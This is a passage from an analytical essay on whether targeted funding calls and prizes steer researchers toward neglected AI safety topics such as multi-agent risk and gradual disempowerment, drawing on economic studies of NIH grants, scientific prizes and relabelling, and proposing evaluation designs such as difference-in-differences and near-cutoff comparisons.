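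Funders also supported the experts' other top choices in the survey, which were mostly tests for dangerous capabilities. The AI Safety Fund ran funding calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity and agent evaluation before the results came out, and Open Philanthropy ran a separate call for better capability evaluations in early 2025. Conference papers matched the experts' preferences less closely. Only 55 of the 2,328 safety papers are on evaluating dangerous capabilities, while 657 are on interpretability. The experts ranked one of the main branches of interpretability, the analysis of features and circuits inside models, 60th, though they disagreed strongly about it. They ranked the testing and use of interpretability methods 13th.

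The case that power concentration is neglected rests on the risk panel and on specialists such as those at Forethought and 80,000 Hours. The technical survey and the Singapore reports offer little support, mainly because neither was designed to assess the topic. Funders of work on gradual disempowerment have even less evidence. A poll asking lawyers, economists and political scientists which research could reduce these two dangers would be more useful than another poll of machine-learning researchers.

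### Growth that calls did not cause

A rise in papers after a funding call may only continue an earlier trend. Suppose researchers publish 10, 15 and 22 multi-agent papers in three successive years, a funder then makes its first grants, and the next year's total is 33. The total was already growing by about 50% a year, so at that rate it would have reached about 33 without the grants. The funder could report an increase of 11 papers even if its grants led to no additional ones.

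Funding calls and papers can also have a common cause, such as companies' deployment of agents. Commercial use alone can greatly increase the number of papers on a topic. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 preprints on training models with human feedback in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time the method was standard in the industry.

Relabelling is a particular problem for counts based on titles and abstracts, because those are the easiest parts of a paper to adapt to a funder's interests. A team that already tests the security of single agents could add a second agent to one experiment and put "multi-agent" in the title. The classifier would probably count the paper as multi-agent safety, although most of the research would be the same as before.

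A funder's name in the acknowledgments shows who helped pay for a paper, but the paper might have appeared anyway. The later work of applicants the funder turned down is better evidence of its effect. The Cooperative AI Foundation, for example, had promising applicants who never resubmitted their proposals. Its grants probably added little if those applicants published similar research with other money, and more if they moved to other subjects. The comparison would be fair only for applicants whose proposals were about as good as the winners'.

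## What targeted calls and prizes did in other sciences

Funders in other sciences have long tried to redirect researchers, and economists have measured some of the results. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research through both targeted calls and open competitions, in which scientists propose their own topics. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants, though Congress also asks for research on particular diseases. Funders who want more work on neglected threat models have much the same aim.

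### The price of a small change

Myers first needed a measure of how far a call was from a scientist's earlier work. He used the formula with which the National Library of Medicine finds related articles. For two documents a and b, it is

similarity(a, b) = Σⱼ w(j, a) × w(j, b),

where w(j, a) is the weight of topic j in document a and the sum runs over every topic. A topic weighs more if the document mentions it often and few other documents mention it at all. Two texts about Zika therefore score higher than two texts about cells.

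Myers then paired potential applicants with calls, more than 20 million pairs in all, and estimated how the chance of applying depended on similarity and on the money available. Because some scientists apply more readily than others, he compared each scientist's decisions across calls. He also had to account for competition, since a bigger budget attracts more rivals, which discourages people from applying. He could see how many scientists applied but not how many each one had expected, so he estimated those expectations from how close everyone else's past work was to the call. Other people's past work should affect a scientist's decision only by making those people likelier rivals.

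Calls mostly attract scientists who already do similar work, and this similarity mattered far more than money. On average, a scientist had about a 5.5 in 10,000 chance of applying to any given call. In one version of the estimate, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) in similarity raised that chance by 17.5 in 10,000, while the same increase in money raised it by about four in 10,000. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the research, reports that being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

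Myers concludes that a scientist would want about four times as much funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from earlier work. The abstract of his working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as $1 million a year. A standard deviation is a small change. In one of his examples, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A close next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and an average one, a standard deviation further away, would be a monkey vaccine against a relative of HIV.

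If the NIH targets subjects that scientists dislike for reasons unrelated to changing direction, part of this price may compensate them for that dislike rather than for the change. A funder planning a call has to pay for both, so the distinction matters less to funders than to economists.

The fourfold figure refers to expected funding, which is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. A $300,000 grant with a 40% chance of success has the same expected funding as a $1.2 million grant with a 10% chance. A small funder could therefore also attract newcomers by improving their odds, for instance by reserving some grants for them. Targeted calls may be worth their cost, because Myers found signs that they attract more productive scientists.

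### Comparing changes

Myers mainly studied who applies. To find out what happens to research afterwards, economists often use a method called difference-in-differences. They measure the change in a group that received funding and subtract the change in a similar group that did not:

effect = (F after − F before) − (C after − C before).

F is the number of papers on the funded topic, and C is the number on a comparison topic. In a hypothetical example, a funder issues a call on the first topic and nobody issues one on the second.

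| | Papers before the call | Papers after the call | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded topic | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| Comparison topic | 30 | 45 | +15 |

The estimated effect is 30 − 15 = 15 papers. This assumes that without the call, both topics would have gained the same number of papers. If they would instead have grown by the same percentage, the funded topic would have reached 30 papers, and the call added 20. Researchers can make either assumption more believable by showing that it held for several years before the call.

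The method estimates the call's effect on the number of papers, but the topic's share of the field also depends on growth elsewhere. The estimate is also noisy when counts are small. If papers appear independently of one another, chance alone would typically move the estimate in this example by about 12 papers, so an estimated effect of 15 papers would be weak evidence that the call did anything.

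### Do researchers follow the money?

Recent studies compare researchers instead of topics, and their results differ on how much targeted funding changes what researchers work on. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, matched British recipients of targeted grants with similar scientists who had won grants for topics they chose themselves. The sample included 10,475 people in physics, engineering and bioscience. The recipients of targeted grants changed topics more, but both groups tended to drift back towards their original interests after the grants ended.

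Results from American energy research are more hopeful. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists' work moved closer to the topic of their grant than matched scientists' work did. The shift was largest under ARPA-E, an energy agency that tries to attract people new to the field, and smaller under general calls.

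RoRI, an institute that studies research funding, found less movement in Norway and Switzerland. Its *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* reports no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger or more abrupt changes of topic than open grants. In both cases, researchers' interests shifted gradually.

The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. RoRI's researchers compared one kind of grant with another, so both kinds may still change what people study. The energy study did not require its matched scientists to have applied for a grant, and scientists who did apply may already have been moving towards the topic.

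Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, studied targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. Applicants moved towards a call's topic more than comparable scientists who had not applied. But funded and rejected applicants moved at a similar rate, so winning the grant had no measurable effect on the direction of their research.

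This has at least three possible explanations. Writing a proposal may have given the rejected applicants new ideas and collaborators, in which case the call redirected even people it did not fund. They may have found money for the same project elsewhere. Or the people who applied may already have been moving towards the topic, in which case the call changed little. Mancuso and Broström say they have not definitively separated the effect of the calls from applicants' self-selection. The answer matters to funders because, if the first explanation is right, a cheap, widely read call could do more than a few large grants.

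### Prizes for past work

Prizes seem to have a stronger association with growth. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each winner to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown in the same way in each of the ten years before the prize, using six measures that included papers, citations and the number of scientists entering the topic.

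They compared the topics with

Δ = log(Y) − log(Ỹ),

where Y is the figure for the prizewinning topic and Ỹ is the average for its five matches. Logarithms turn the comparison into one of percentages. Ten years after the prize, Δ for the number of papers was 0.335, which means that prizewinning topics produced about 40% more papers than their matches. They also attracted 37% more new scientists, and the number of existing researchers who kept publishing on the topic was 55% higher.

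Extra grants do not seem to explain the growth. In a subset of 2,853 topics with NIH support, funding before the prize was no higher than in the matched topics, and it stayed flat afterwards. Prize money predicted only slightly faster growth in citations. Growth was much greater after prizes for recent work than after prizes for older work.

Jin and colleagues describe the link as a statistical association and do not claim that prizes cause growth. A good committee may recognise that a topic is about to grow before the data show it, and matching topics on past growth would not correct for this. About 40% of the prizewinning topics did not outgrow their matches.

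These prizes also work differently from contests such as Concordia or SafeBench. A prize for past work honours someone who has already built up a subject, and it may persuade younger scientists that the subject leads to a career. Contest organisers set a task in advance and pay for the best entries, and entrants can then return to their previous work. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a review for the research group Rethink Priorities, found little empirical evidence that prizes increase innovation, but some evidence that they can steer it. The review also rates prestige as a stronger incentive than cash.

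An annual award for research on gradual disempowerment might therefore do more for the subject than a contest with more prize money. But the award would need past work to recognise. The typical winner in Jin and colleagues' data had a long record on the prize's topic, and few people have a long record on gradual disempowerment.

### Real change and relabelling

A US case shows how to look for relabelling, although the pressure in that case was to avoid certain topics. In early 2025, news organisations published lists of words, such as "diversity" and "climate crisis", that US agencies were flagging in grant applications. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) compared economists at universities that depend heavily on federal money with economists at other universities, before and after the lists appeared.

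Rohner and colleagues used about 28,000 working papers, which are dated close to when they were written because economists release them before journal review. A language model judged whether each flagged word appeared in a discussion of gender, race or the environment. The probability that a paper used a flagged word in such a discussion fell by 2.5 percentage points more at the universities most dependent on federal money. The decline also appeared in papers that did not credit a federal grant, so Rohner and colleagues suspect that many economists were censoring themselves.

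About half of the decline came from papers whose main research question was about gender, race or the environment, which suggests that some economists changed their subject rather than just rewording their abstracts. The other half came from papers on other questions, where dropping a mention may have changed little. Some of the first half could also be relabelling, because a paper that kept the same question but avoided the flagged words would still count toward the decline.

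Fear of losing a grant may affect people differently from the hope of winning one, so the proportions will not carry over to calls for proposals. The method could still help someone count multi-agent papers. They could have a model identify each paper's main question separately from its vocabulary, then check whether agents interact throughout the experiments or only in the abstract.

RoRI also found that papers crediting a targeted grant were more distinctively on the grant's topic than the same researchers' other papers. Researchers may credit a grant on the papers that fit it best. If so, a funder that counts only those papers will overestimate how much it has redirected researchers' work.

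### Testing the AI safety calls

The joint multi-agent call of June 2026 suits a difference-in-differences study. Researchers could count papers on the topics it named, and papers on the security of single agents, for several years before and after the first grants. Companies' use of agents should encourage research on both subjects, so subtracting the change in single-agent papers from the change in papers on the named topics would remove some of that shared effect.

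The comparison would still have faults. Other funders pay for work on single agents, so it would measure only what the call did beyond their support. If the call drew researchers away from single-agent security, the method would count each move twice, once as a gain for the funded topic and once as a loss for the comparison, so a shift of five papers would look like an effect of ten. The major machine-learning conferences also publish so few multi-agent safety papers that chance could hide a moderate effect.

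Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one is more promising, because reviewers' scores are imprecise and the two groups should be much alike on average. Suppose that before a call, papers on gradual disempowerment made up 10% of the work of both groups and of similar people who never applied. Three years later, the share is 40% for the narrowly funded, 30% for the narrowly rejected and 15% for the non-applicants. The grant itself then added 10 percentage points. The rejected applicants also moved 15 points more than the non-applicants, either because applying changed their plans or because they already intended to work on the subject.

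This design provides little evidence about outstanding applicants, who would have won under any reviewer, and it needs many people near the cutoff. The British government's Systemic AI Safety Grants programme shortlisted 82 proposals and made 20 awards, which might be enough for a rough comparison if other programmes supplied similar data. Funders that judge applications as they arrive often have no clear cutoff, but they could draw lots among proposals they consider equally good. This would create a fair comparison at almost no cost.

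Outside researchers would need the funders to release:

- the names of all applicants, including those they rejected, and the dates of their decisions
- reviewers' scores, the cutoff and the reasons for any exceptions
- the original proposals, to compare with what applicants did later
- the amounts that applicants requested and received
- any other funding that applicants reported, then or later

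Applicants may not want the public to know they were rejected, so funders could ask for consent on the application form and share the records with independent researchers under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers would have to count reports, software and policy work as well as papers.

### How AI safety differs from medicine

AI safety researchers are younger on average than senior medical scientists and have less past work to abandon, so they should be easier to redirect. In Jin and colleagues' study, almost half of the scientists who entered a prizewinning topic were publishing for the first time. A call that reaches students may therefore change a field more than one that tries to redirect its professors.

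AI safety projects are also faster and need less equipment. One piece of equipment in a medical laboratory often costs more than $100,000, according to Myers, whereas a researcher who tests language models can move to a new question with much of the same software. At the NIH's price of an extra $1 million a year per scientist, the multi-agent call's $10 million would pay for ten scientists to make a small change of direction for one year. The price in AI safety is probably lower. But researchers can change back just as easily, so the drift that Madsen and Nielsen observed in Britain could happen sooner after grants of one or two years.

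AI safety has few funders, so each grant should matter more. A rejected applicant in Sweden may have had several other places to apply, while someone who wants to study gradual disempowerment has few. The gap between funded and rejected applicants could therefore be wider than Mancuso and Broström found. Researchers who depend on a few funders also have a stronger reason to relabel their work. If a dominant funder's call influences people who never apply, a comparison with non-applicants will underestimate its effect.

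Funders have to compete with AI companies for researchers. A funder must offer a machine-learning researcher enough to turn down a company salary, and may pay to train someone in multi-agent safety who then leaves for a company that publishes little. Sudden increases in funding can make this worse by raising costs faster than the supply of researchers. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, looks at the five years in which the NIH's budget doubled. The number of American biomedical publications kept rising steadily, but not much faster than before, and a slower budget increase might have achieved more. Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget is growing much faster than the NIH's did.

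Changing direction may also make research worse. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that scientists could produce less influential work when targeted funding pushes them out of their usual areas, and supports funding people who already work in the targeted area. For multi-agent risk, these include game theorists and security researchers. For power concentration, they are more likely to be constitutional lawyers, political scientists and former officials, who would have to change direction much less than an interpretability specialist would. But Popp and colleagues' finding about ARPA-E suggests that a funder can bring in newcomers if it designs the programme for them.
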